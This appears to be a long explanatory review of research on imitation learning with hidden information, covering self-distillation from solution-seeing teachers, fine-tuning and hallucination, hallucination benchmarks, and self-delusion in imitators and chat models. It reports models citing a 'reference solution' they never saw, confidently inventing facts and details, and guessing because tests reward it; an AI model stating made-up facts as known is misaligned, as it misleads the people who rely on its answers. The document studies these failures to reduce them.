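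They tested the argument on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. Over 100 steps, the model referred more and more often to a "reference solution" it had not been given. In one answer, it expressed doubt about its own calculation because the result supposedly differed from the reference solution. The student's divergence from the teacher soon stopped falling, but it fell steadily with a separate teacher that was given only the problem.

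The mathematics proves that the loss has a floor, but not that the deviations build up, since they might cancel out. The case for leakage therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Averaging alone could also explain the phantom references. If the teacher tends to mention the reference solution regardless of what it contains, so does the average teacher, and a student that matches the average perfectly will cite a solution it has never seen.

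### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

A teacher's success can be a poor guide to how much a student will learn from that teacher. In *PAST*, Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove this with a task in which a model must write a string of T bits and succeeds only if all the bits are the same. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or one time in 512 for ten bits.

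The teacher is given the student's completed attempt and recommends the attempt's last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote its own answer, all the bits would match and it would succeed every time. During training, however, the student has only the bits it has written so far, which carry no information about the last one. Given those bits, the teacher's recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every position. The average is a fair coin toss, which is what the student does already, so training changes nothing.

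The student could succeed without the hidden bit by tossing a coin for the first bit and then repeating that bit, but the teacher never recommends this strategy.

Feng and colleagues divide the difference between teacher and student into the conditional mutual information, which the student can't learn, and the divergence between the average teacher and the current student, which it can. In the matching-bits task, the whole difference is conditional mutual information.

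### How much does the solution help?

In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues measured the informed teacher's advantage in Qwen3, a family of open language models. They interrupted the model's own attempts at mathematics problems at various points, then let it continue with or without the worked solution. The figures show how often it reached the correct answer. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

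| Original attempt | Model size | With the solution | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1.7B | 77% | 37% |
| Failed | 4B | 67% | 50% |
| Correct | 1.7B | 99% | 95% |
| Correct | 4B | 99% | 97% |

The solution makes a large difference on failed attempts and almost none on correct ones. A solution to an unrelated problem reduced the smaller model's recovery rate to 32 per cent, so the content of the solution matters too. Yet about 70 per cent of the training used attempts that never reached a correct answer, where the teacher relies most on information the student doesn't have.

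Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the solution to a mathematics problem is, strictly speaking, hidden computation, since a capable enough student could work it out. For a student that can't, it has the same effect as hidden information, and the gap should narrow as models improve. In their test, it narrowed from 40 percentage points at 1.7B parameters to 17 at 4B.

The benefit of self-distillation shrank as well. Averaged over three sets of competition problems, it raised scores by 3.05 points for the 1.7B model, 1.98 for the 4B and 0.14 for the 8B. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the solution having less to add when the student is stronger. The training budget also seems to matter, since the 8B model finished about 2.2 points above its starting score in a longer run with larger batches.

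Later work casts doubt on the shrinking gap. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) selected attempts in which two other models had both found a mathematical error. Providing the solution raised the recovery rate by 26.0, 22.5 and 25.5 points at 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters, with no clear decline as size increased. They also asked the teacher to judge whether partial attempts were correct so far. Even with the solution, it flagged only 13 to 26 per cent of the attempts that contained an error, so it could reach the right answer without recognising where the student had gone wrong.

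### Is the student learning from the solution?

When a student improves after training with a teacher that has seen the solution, the solution may not be the cause. Qiu and Agarwal trained other students in the same way with a teacher that saw only the problem, and those students did better than the ones whose teacher had seen the solution, by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. At 1.7B, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

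The size of the gains depended on Qwen3's thinking mode, a setting that makes the model write out its reasoning in a separate block before it answers. The large gains came when the teacher had this mode on and the student had it off in both training and testing. When the student had it on during testing, the choice of teacher made little difference.

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with thinking mode off throughout. When the 1.7B student was trained simply to match the informed teacher, its score on a 30-question competition fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 per cent, and its answers became a third shorter. Robert and Qader explain why this can happen. A teacher that already knows the answer rarely needs words such as "wait" and "maybe", so its guidance discourages the student from using them. Like a polished proof,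 that guidance leaves out the search for the answer, which the student still has to do.

However, the standard method doesn't match the teacher exactly, because it caps how much each possible next token can add to the loss to keep training stable. Once a token reaches the cap, the loss no longer pushes the student directly towards it, even though the teacher favours it more than the student does. He and colleagues found that with a very low cap, the student moved away from the teacher while its scores rose, from 26.3 to 49.6 per cent at 8B. The averaging result describes the uncapped loss, so it isn't enough to predict what the capped method will do.

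He and colleagues then deliberately trained students to diverge from the teacher. The 8B model reached 73.8 per cent, and still reached 71.5 per cent when the teacher's solutions belonged to unrelated problems. Its answers became several times longer. These scores are close to the 75.1 per cent that Hossain and colleagues recorded for the untrained 8B model on the same competition, evidently with thinking mode on. The training may therefore have restored the model's existing tendency to reason at length.

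Both sets of results come from Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, and He and colleagues used one training seed per experiment. Still, the results make it hard to treat gains from self-distillation as a measure of how much the student learns from the solution.

### Proposed remedies

One approach is to imitate the expert only where the student could have reached the same decision. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary program to predict the expert's action from what the student sees. The student imitates the expert where this program predicts confidently and learns from rewards elsewhere. This did better than pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a range of simulated tasks, including the game of doors.

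Hossain and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models in a method called OASIS. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and training uses the shortest one with a correct final answer. The teacher usually sees one of the student's unsuccessful attempts instead of a worked solution. The gains over the untrained model were similar across model sizes, at 3.64 points for 1.7B, 3.84 for 4B and 3.19 for 8B. But at 1.7B, OASIS generated about 16 times as much text as standard self-distillation. At 4B, the standard method almost matched OASIS when it had more training problems, scoring 63.6 against 63.7.

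Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, make the decision token by token. Where the teacher's probabilities differ greatly from the student's, they assume the solution has influenced the teacher too much and move the training target back towards the student's probabilities. On science questions, this improved accuracy by up to 4.2 per cent over earlier methods. A large difference is an imperfect signal, though, because it can also occur when the teacher is correcting a mistake the student could have learned to avoid.

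In Yang and colleagues' method, RLSD, training makes an attempt more or less likely depending on whether its final answer is correct. The teacher, which sees the solution, affects only how strongly each token counts. Across five tests of reasoning with images, RLSD averaged 56.2 per cent, compared with 53.9 for GRPO (a standard form of reinforcement learning), 52.5 for self-distillation and 51.5 for the untrained model.

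Other methods change the teacher. *PAST* trains the teacher on the student's completed attempts. The teacher learns to preserve what the student did in successful attempts and, in failed ones, to find a correct continuation close to how the student would write. At 1.7 billion parameters, the student averaged 48.4, against 42.8 for standard self-distillation. At 4 billion, a single run raised the average by less than a point and lowered the score on one of the three competitions. *MASS* (2026) hides different parts of the solution from the teacher and combines the resulting views so that no single view dominates.

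It may also help to show the teacher something less specific than a solution. Robert and Qader tested this on a set of exam questions, with a stronger model teaching a weaker one. Students scored 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw hints about the steps without the calculations. They suggest that extra information is safe to give the teacher when the student could work it out from what it will have in use. A plan for solving the problem often meets that condition, but a bare answer doesn't because it includes nothing the student could use to derive it.

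Qiu and Agarwal recommend comparing every such method with otherwise identical training in which the teacher doesn't see the solution. The main results for RLSD and *PAST* don't include that comparison, so it isn't clear how much of their improvement depends on the hidden information.

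## Why copied answers can be confidently wrong

People who write down an answer to a factual question usually know it, and those who don't know mostly write nothing. The text records the answer but not the knowledge behind it, so an imitator can learn to give answers without learning when it knows enough to give them. Researchers call the resulting plausible, confident but false statements hallucinations.

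### Learning to answer without knowing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained language model as containing a network of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. Suppose someone writing training examples correctly gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The example teaches the model to report facts it has stored if it picked up that title in pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to name a film even when it lacks the information.

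Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible outcomes in the second case. The model may simply memorise the answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, as its developers want, but then it learns to make things up. Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a document, because the writer and the model both have the document.

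Gao (2021) made an earlier and more general version of this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. An imitator that averages over hidden information in effect guesses the missing facts, then acts as confidently as a person who had seen them, without showing that it guessed. Gao pointed out that hidden computation causes the same problem. People who are good at mental arithmetic rarely use a calculator, and an imitator will copy this habit even if it is worse at arithmetic.

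Training on a person's answers can also teach a model to withhold facts it knows. This happens if the person writes "I don't know" when asked the length of an obscure river, but the model read the figure in pretraining. Goldberg expected both errors when developers train one model on another's answers, because the two models know different things.

Some readers of Goldberg's note weren't convinced. One cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Schulman co-wrote. In that paper, models fine-tuned on human answers hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and models that were also trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. A third asked why fine-tuning wouldn't just add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Nobody in the discussion could point to a direct test.

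### Sorting facts into known and unknown

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts a model could already recall. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Each question went into ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next token, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the 170 answers for each question to sort the facts into four categories.

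| Category | How the model answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Likeliest answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Likeliest answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Likeliest answer never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different proportions of Unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so memorising the training answers couldn't help. If the score fell, the model had become worse at using facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

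The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the Unknown facts did clear damage. A simple formula fitted the results well:

```
accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all training facts)
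                    − 8.3 · (Unknown facts learned / all training facts)
```

The damage was greatest when the training set contained only Unknown facts. On HighlyKnown test questions, that model scored 95.6 per cent if training stopped early and 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question not in the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds, much as Schulman had suggested.

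### A replication with a different explanation

The 2024 experiment used a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it on two newer families of open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and found the same pattern. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy held steady when the training set contained only known facts.

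The evidence supports the finding better than the explanation. If fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model a habit of making things up, any unknown fact should have that effect, whatever its form. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names resembling real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers made of letters and digits. The model learned both kinds perfectly. Its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, but by at most four points after it learned a million identifiers.

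With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for partly scrambled names, and 10.3 for the full name-like versions. The more closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled that of real cities, the greater the loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the new facts interfere with similar old ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model slightly more likely to put Milan there too. They cut a 15-point loss to about 2 by penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned the new facts.

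This corrects the 2024 interpretation but doesn't refute Schulman's argument. Both experiments count errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman and Goldberg worried about questions it could never answer. Identifiers also look so unlike place names that a model could learn to guess only when asked about identifiers. Interference between similar names also doesn't obviously explain why the damage in the earlier experiment spread to unrelated kinds of question.

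### Errors that start in pretraining

A rival explanation doesn't depend on fine-tuning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take an equal mix of true statements from the training data and random false ones. Use the language model as a judge, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

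```
rate of false output ≥ 2 · (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ
```

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model never saw someone's birthday, it can't distinguish the right date from the others, so it misjudges many statements and the bound on false output is high.

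For arbitrary facts like these, a pretrained model's rate of false outputs is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. The proof assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, and it allows the data to include any number of people saying they don't know.

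Later training could remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

Making a model more cautious can reduce its right answers as well as its wrong ones. For a follow-up experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent of all questions, but also cut right answers from 71 to 61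 per cent. A developer who compares models on accuracy alone would leave the safeguard out.

### Where the explanations disagree

Both explanations could be right, since they concern different stages of training, but they lead to different predictions. Schulman attributes false statements to the answers that people write for fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues expect them even from a model that has never seen such answers, and they cite later work that largely supports the link between these errors and facts seen only once in training. Pretrained models can also be well calibrated while they produce these errors. GPT-4 was close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning. A model may spread its probability over hundreds of dates, but whichever date it samples will appear in a sentence worded as confidently as those in its training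 data.

Experiments by Gekhman and Kaplan kept the scoring fixed and changed the facts in the fine-tuning set. They show that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts causes additional errors that don't follow from either the pretraining bound or the scoring argument.

The reverse test keeps the model fixed and changes the scoring. When Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rules to each question, the models abstained more often as the rules grew harsher. So some of the guessing depends on what the question seems to call for, and can be reduced without retraining. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. Bad incentives in the test can't explain those scores, because the models had been given the rules and would have done better by never answering.

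### Why the writer can't supply the missing label

If one model was pretrained on text about the Han Solo film and another wasn't, the first should answer the question and the second should say it doesn't know. The same human-written answer can't be right for both, however carefully it is written, because the correct response depends on what each model learned in pretraining. Goldberg noted that developers who don't know what a model has learned can teach it only crude rules, such as never answering questions about people.

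Gekhman and colleagues had tested the model on every fact, so they knew which ones were Unknown to it. In a training set that was half Unknown, they replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know" and fine-tuned again. With early stopping, the model fine-tuned without this change answered every test question and got 43.0 per cent right. The model fine-tuned with it answered 58.7 per cent of the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57 to about 22 per cent of all questions.

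Correct answers also fell, from 43 to about 36 per cent of all questions. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model was probably also failing to give facts it could have recalled. The labels were specific to PaLM 2-S, so developers of another model would need to repeat the testing. Gekhman and colleagues report that the makers of Llama 3 took a related approach, matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

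Schulman thought that language models can often tell whether they know the answer to a simple question. He believed that copying human examples can teach a model how to express doubt but not when to express it. He proposed using reinforcement learning to teach when, because it scores the model's own answers.

### How often current models guess

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that penalises wrong answers and allows a model to abstain. The firm defines its hallucination rate as

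```
hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly
```

On the Artificial Analysis results page, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B are next, at 12 and 13 per cent. So learning from human text doesn't make frequent guessing unavoidable. The rates don't show which step of training made the difference, though, and they can't settle the dispute between Schulman's explanation and Kalai's.

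A low hallucination rate isn't a sign of knowledge either. None of the three models with the lowest rates leads on accuracy or on the firm's overall score, which penalises wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the page, answering 67 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, at 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

The hallucination rate also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent but is wrong on only one question in ten.

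The rate also can't detect the opposite error, in which a model has a fact but says "I don't know." An abstention counts the same whether or not the model had the fact, so a developer could lower the rate by training a model to abstain too often. This would show up only as lower accuracy, which would look as if the model lacked the facts.

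## When a model takes its own words as evidence

Once a model has written a guess, the guess becomes part of the text it continues. If the model then treats the guess as written by someone who knew the answer, one unfounded statement can lead to others. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyzes this error, called self-delusion, in problems small enough to solve exactly.

### The prize and the frog

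One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An imitator learns from a long record of these games. The record lists the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The imitator makes no mistakes when it only watches the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the imitator predicts a prize with certainty, because an expert who opens box 1 must know that the prize is there.

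When the imitator has to play, it has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In every recorded game where somebody opened box 1, the prize was in it, so the imitator again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain about box 2. But its choice is an intervention, like the visitor turning on the farmer's sprinkler by hand. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

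Let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what was inside. The imitator can update its probabilities for θ in two ways, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

```
P(θ | a, o)      ∝  P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
P(θ | do(a), o)  ∝  P(θ) ·            P(o | θ, a)
```

The two calculations differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. The term belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, because θ influenced the expert's choice, but not when the imitator acted without knowing θ. The imitator can still learn from the result of its action, but not from having taken it.

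With a perfect expert, the first formula fails if the box turns out to contain a frog. It gives both locations a value of zero, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

The right formula depends on what causes what. If a host waited for the player to choose and then put the prize in the chosen box, the player would be right to expect a prize. Similarly, when a model names the detective in its own story, the name becomes a fact of the story, and later sentences should rely on it. But naming someone as a real paper's author doesn't change who wrote it.

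### Five slot machines

Most experts make mistakes, and most results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues therefore also use a five-armed bandit, a standard test problem like a row of five slot machines. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best.

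Suppose the imitator's first pull, chosen at random, pays nothing. All five arms were equally likely to be the best, so only the remaining terms matter:

```
            arm it pulled           each other arm
naive       0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15       0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075
correct     0.25                    0.75
```

After scaling these values to add up to 1, the naive imitator gives the arm that failed a probability of 1/3 and each other arm 1/6. The correct values are 1/13 for the arm that failed and 3/13 for each of the others. The failure has made the naive imitator more confident in the failed arm, raising its probability from 1/5 to 1/3.

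A failure cuts the odds that the arm is best to a third. But the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other, so the naive imitator treats its own choice of the arm as evidence and multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double with each failure on the same arm.

| Failures in a row on one arm | Naive probability that it is the best | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
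| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. Each digit below shows which arm the imitator pulled, and arm 1 was the best.

```
Naive                        Correct
34333 33333 33333 33333      14431 11531 11411 11111
21212 11111 11111 11111      54534 53323 11155 11111
55222 25241 22222 22225      21115 45414 51111 14111
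```

In the first naive run, the imitator pulled arm 3 on 19 of its 20 turns and collected five rewards, exactly the average for a bad arm. In the second run it settled on the best arm, and in the third on arm 2. The imitators that used the correct formula tried more arms early, and all three ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

Six short runs only illustrate the problem, and both imitators in them followed a formula. Vuorio and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train recurrent neural networks, which have a memory of earlier steps, on unlimited recordings of the same expert. The networks learned to behave almost exactly like the naive formula. That formula was the best possible predictor of the next pull while the expert chose the arms, so a test on held-back recordings would not have revealed the problem. When the networks chose the arms themselves, they did much worse than the expert.

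### Latching

An imitator that treats its own earlier action as the expert's choice tends to repeat it, which researchers call latching. Engineers call it the copycat problem in driving, where it can occur even when nothing is hidden. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied when it happens in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In their version of the bandit, each pull produces a sometimes false signal of whether the arm was right. They varied how often the expert erred and how often the signal was false.

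They compared two imitators. One used the naive formula, which off-policy learning produces because all its training situations come from the expert. This formula treats every action so far as the expert's, as if the expert had only just handed over control. The other used the correct formula, which on-policy learning produces because the imitator learns from situations it created itself.

The on-policy imitator eventually matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy imitator matched the expert at some noise levels and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, and after 2,000 steps its success rate was still one in five, the same as guessing.

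The naive formula shows why the boundary is sharp. If the expert errs 10 per cent of the time, it pulls the right arm 36 times as often as any one wrong arm, so the imitator multiplies an arm's odds by 36 whenever it pulls that arm itself. If signals are false 10 per cent of the time, a "wrong" signal divides the odds by only 9, and the imitator grows more confident in a bad arm with each failure. If signals are false 1 per cent of the time, a "wrong" signal divides the odds by 99, and the imitator grows less confident with each failure. Over thousands of steps, even a small imbalance either way leads to near certainty.

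By the same arithmetic, a less reliable expert can be safer to imitate, as Swamy and colleagues observed in their results. If the expert errs half the time, its choices are weaker evidence about which arm is best, and pulling an arm multiplies the odds by only 4. Vuorio and colleagues likewise expect the delusion to be worst when the expert is consistent and the results of its actions are noisy.

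Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy learning can match the expert's average reward in the long run under certain conditions. The history must eventually reveal the hidden information, the imitator must be able to recover from early mistakes, and the family of models must include one that can use the history to act as the expert would. The bandit meets all of these conditions, since a bad pull wastes only one turn and the best arm never changes. If a hidden fact changed at every step and left only a brief trace, a longer history would not help.

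The proof bounds the imitator's average shortfall per step by ε × H. Here ε is how much the imitator's behaviour still differs from the expert's in the situations its own actions lead to, and H is the largest loss a single mistake can cause if an expert then takes over. For off-policy learning, the bound instead adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones, and Swamy and colleagues show that errors do add up this way in some problems. In those problems, an imitator can predict the expert almost perfectly by the end of a recording and still never recover from its own early mistakes.

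Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed. The expert knew the target, while the imitator for one robot received only a signal that it was running too fast or too slowly. The imitator needed to remember what it had done to work out the target. But a cloned imitator performed worse with the last five steps of its history than without them. An on-policy imitator with the same history showed no such sharp drop. Each result comes from only four training runs.

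### Asking the expert along the way

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching, in which an expert comments on what the imitator does.

1. The training program picks a hidden fact θ, such as which arm is best, and shows it only to the expert.
2. The imitator gives a probability for each action the expert might take next.
3. The imitator picks its own action at random according to those probabilities.
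4. The expert, who knows θ and has seen everything up to this point, says what it would have done. The imitator's penalty is the usual logarithmic loss for that action.
5. The training program discards the expert's answer and continues from the imitator's action. The imitator also learns to predict the result.
6. The process repeats from step 2.

The teaching is counterfactual because the expert's action never takes place. Training penalizes the imitator only for giving a low probability to what the expert would have done, not for the action it took.

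This works because the imitator chose its past actions without seeing θ, so among training runs with the same history, the expert's answers occur with the frequencies P(expert's action | do(past actions), results). An imitator minimises its loss by matching these frequencies, so it learns the correct formula without being taught about causes. In the game with the boxes, it finds a frog half the time and learns to predict a frog half the time.

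The procedure resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed to remedy compounding errors. DAgger runs the imitator, asks the expert what they would have done in the situations the imitator reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the imitator. Both methods need an expert who can respond to the imitator's behaviour.

DAgger was designed to solve a different problem, distribution shift, and assumes nothing about hidden information. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger would have little advantage over ordinary cloning if an imitator could already predict the expert's actions perfectly. With hidden information, cloning remains biased, so the expert's comments are necessary. In practice, DAgger can fix both problems. Vuorio and colleagues found that in three simulated control tasks, it quickly brought imitators close to the performance of those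 that could see the hidden information.

Recordings can't normally replace the live expert. If a recording starts with the expert pulling arm 2 but the imitator picks arm 4, the recording doesn't show what arm 4 would have paid or what the expert would have done next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 4 doesn't help, since the expert in that one may have pulled arm 4 because it was the best. Collecting more recordings doesn't help either, since in the game with the boxes, a record of a million expert games contains no frogs.

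However, Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings are enough if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays the same throughout each one, and the expert keeps trying every action in every situation. Each recording then shows how every action turns out, so the imitator can learn about θ from results alone. The careless expert in the bandit problem would meet the last condition, but the perfect expert with the boxes wouldn't.

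For less ideal cases, they let the imitator practise. It explores without knowing θ, learns to infer θ from the results of its actions, and then applies this to the expert's recordings. Without a live expert, this method matched DAgger in two of the three control tasks and came close in the third. Swamy and colleagues' theory also covers methods that use practice in place of a live expert and learn which rewards the expert seems to pursue, but one of these, GAIL, did worse than ordinary cloning in two of the tasks.

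### From actions to sentences

Pretraining relies on recordings alone because the people who wrote most web pages aren't available to say what they would have written after a model's sentence. Ortega and colleagues show what this means for a conversation using three words, x₁, x₂ and x₃, where the user wrote the first and third and the model wrote the second. Here θ is whatever human writers know, feel or intend but leave out of the text.

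```
P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃)      ∝  P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)
P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)  ∝  P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) ·                 P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)
```

Pretraining on human text teaches a model the first formula, in which all three words come from people who know θ, but a chat model needs the second. Since the same word can come from either side of a conversation, the model would have to learn to handle each word differently depending on which side it came from.

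Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A user asks about a research paper, and the model, unsure who wrote it, happens to pick "Maxwell". Once that name is in the text, the model continues as though Maxwell were known to be the author, because people who wrote such sentences in the training data generally knew who the author was.

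The size of the effect depends on the context. If the user has pasted in the paper's title page, the author's name is settled before the model writes anything, and the extra term makes almost no difference. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion may be negligible in many practical settings. They expect it to matter when the context is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. They illustrate the result with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer says the menu has tacos instead, the assistant agrees, but it offers cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

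Training a model on its own output can make the delusion worse or better. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up on the web and in its later training data, the text will reinforce the model's wrong inferences. Douglas and colleagues instead trained a model on its own attempts and their actual results, using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed. The expert always knew the whole combination, so a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) learned from the expert's games that the lock opens after the last switch.

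When this transformer played, it predicted that its own guesses would open the lock too. Douglas and colleagues measured the divergence between its predictions of success and the true probabilities (zero would mean no delusion). After the model trained on its own games, with failures labelled as such, the divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The extra training taught the model that it was guessing, but gave it no information about the hidden part of the combination.

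A model can also draw the wrong conclusion about who is acting. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few of those who started with a diamond chose two more. A model that learned from these players and imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, imitating the winners would lead it to choose two more and win. But it treats a first diamond as the move of a random player who probably won't choose two more, although it will be making those choices itself.

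Repeatedly training the model on its own winning games also corrects this. In the card game, the share of opening diamonds would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round and 2/3 after two. When Douglas and colleagues tried the method on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, the model's average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds.

### Do language models over-trust what they have said?

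Douglas and colleagues left experiments on full-scale language models to future work. Researchers have since found several ways these models rely too heavily on their own earlier statements, but self-delusion is only one possible explanation.

The experiment closest to the theory is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, with the first one either visible or replaced by "xx". In some versions, they added advice from a second, fictitious model. Averaged over all versions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

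Gemma produced its first answer from information it already had, so seeing the answer again added no information about the city, yet the model became more confident in it. The extra term P(a | θ) would produce this effect, but so would a general tendency to be consistent or to copy an answer already in the text. The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, which self-delusion doesn't explain.

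Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took logs of real conversations between people and AI systems, had GPT-5.2 write new replies, and had another model judge them. In 104 of 729 replies (14.3 per cent), something from an earlier reply had wrongly carried over. For instance, a model wrongly reused a setting from its code for one data analysis method in its code for another.

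To test whether the length of the conversations alone was confusing the model, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. This rules out length as the whole explanation, but not ordinary copying, because removing the replies also removed any false facts the model could have copied from them. Most of the earlier replies in the logs came from other models, so GPT-5.2 was relying on words that the conversation only labelled as its own.

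Another test by Huang and colleagues comes closer to the Maxwell example, because here the user does have information that the model lacks. The user reveals a school mathematics problem one piece at a time, and the model often answers before it has all the pieces. Removing the model's earlier replies partly restored accuracy. In one case, the model had invented a detail early on and relied on it, in place of the user's information, over several turns until it reached a wrong answer.

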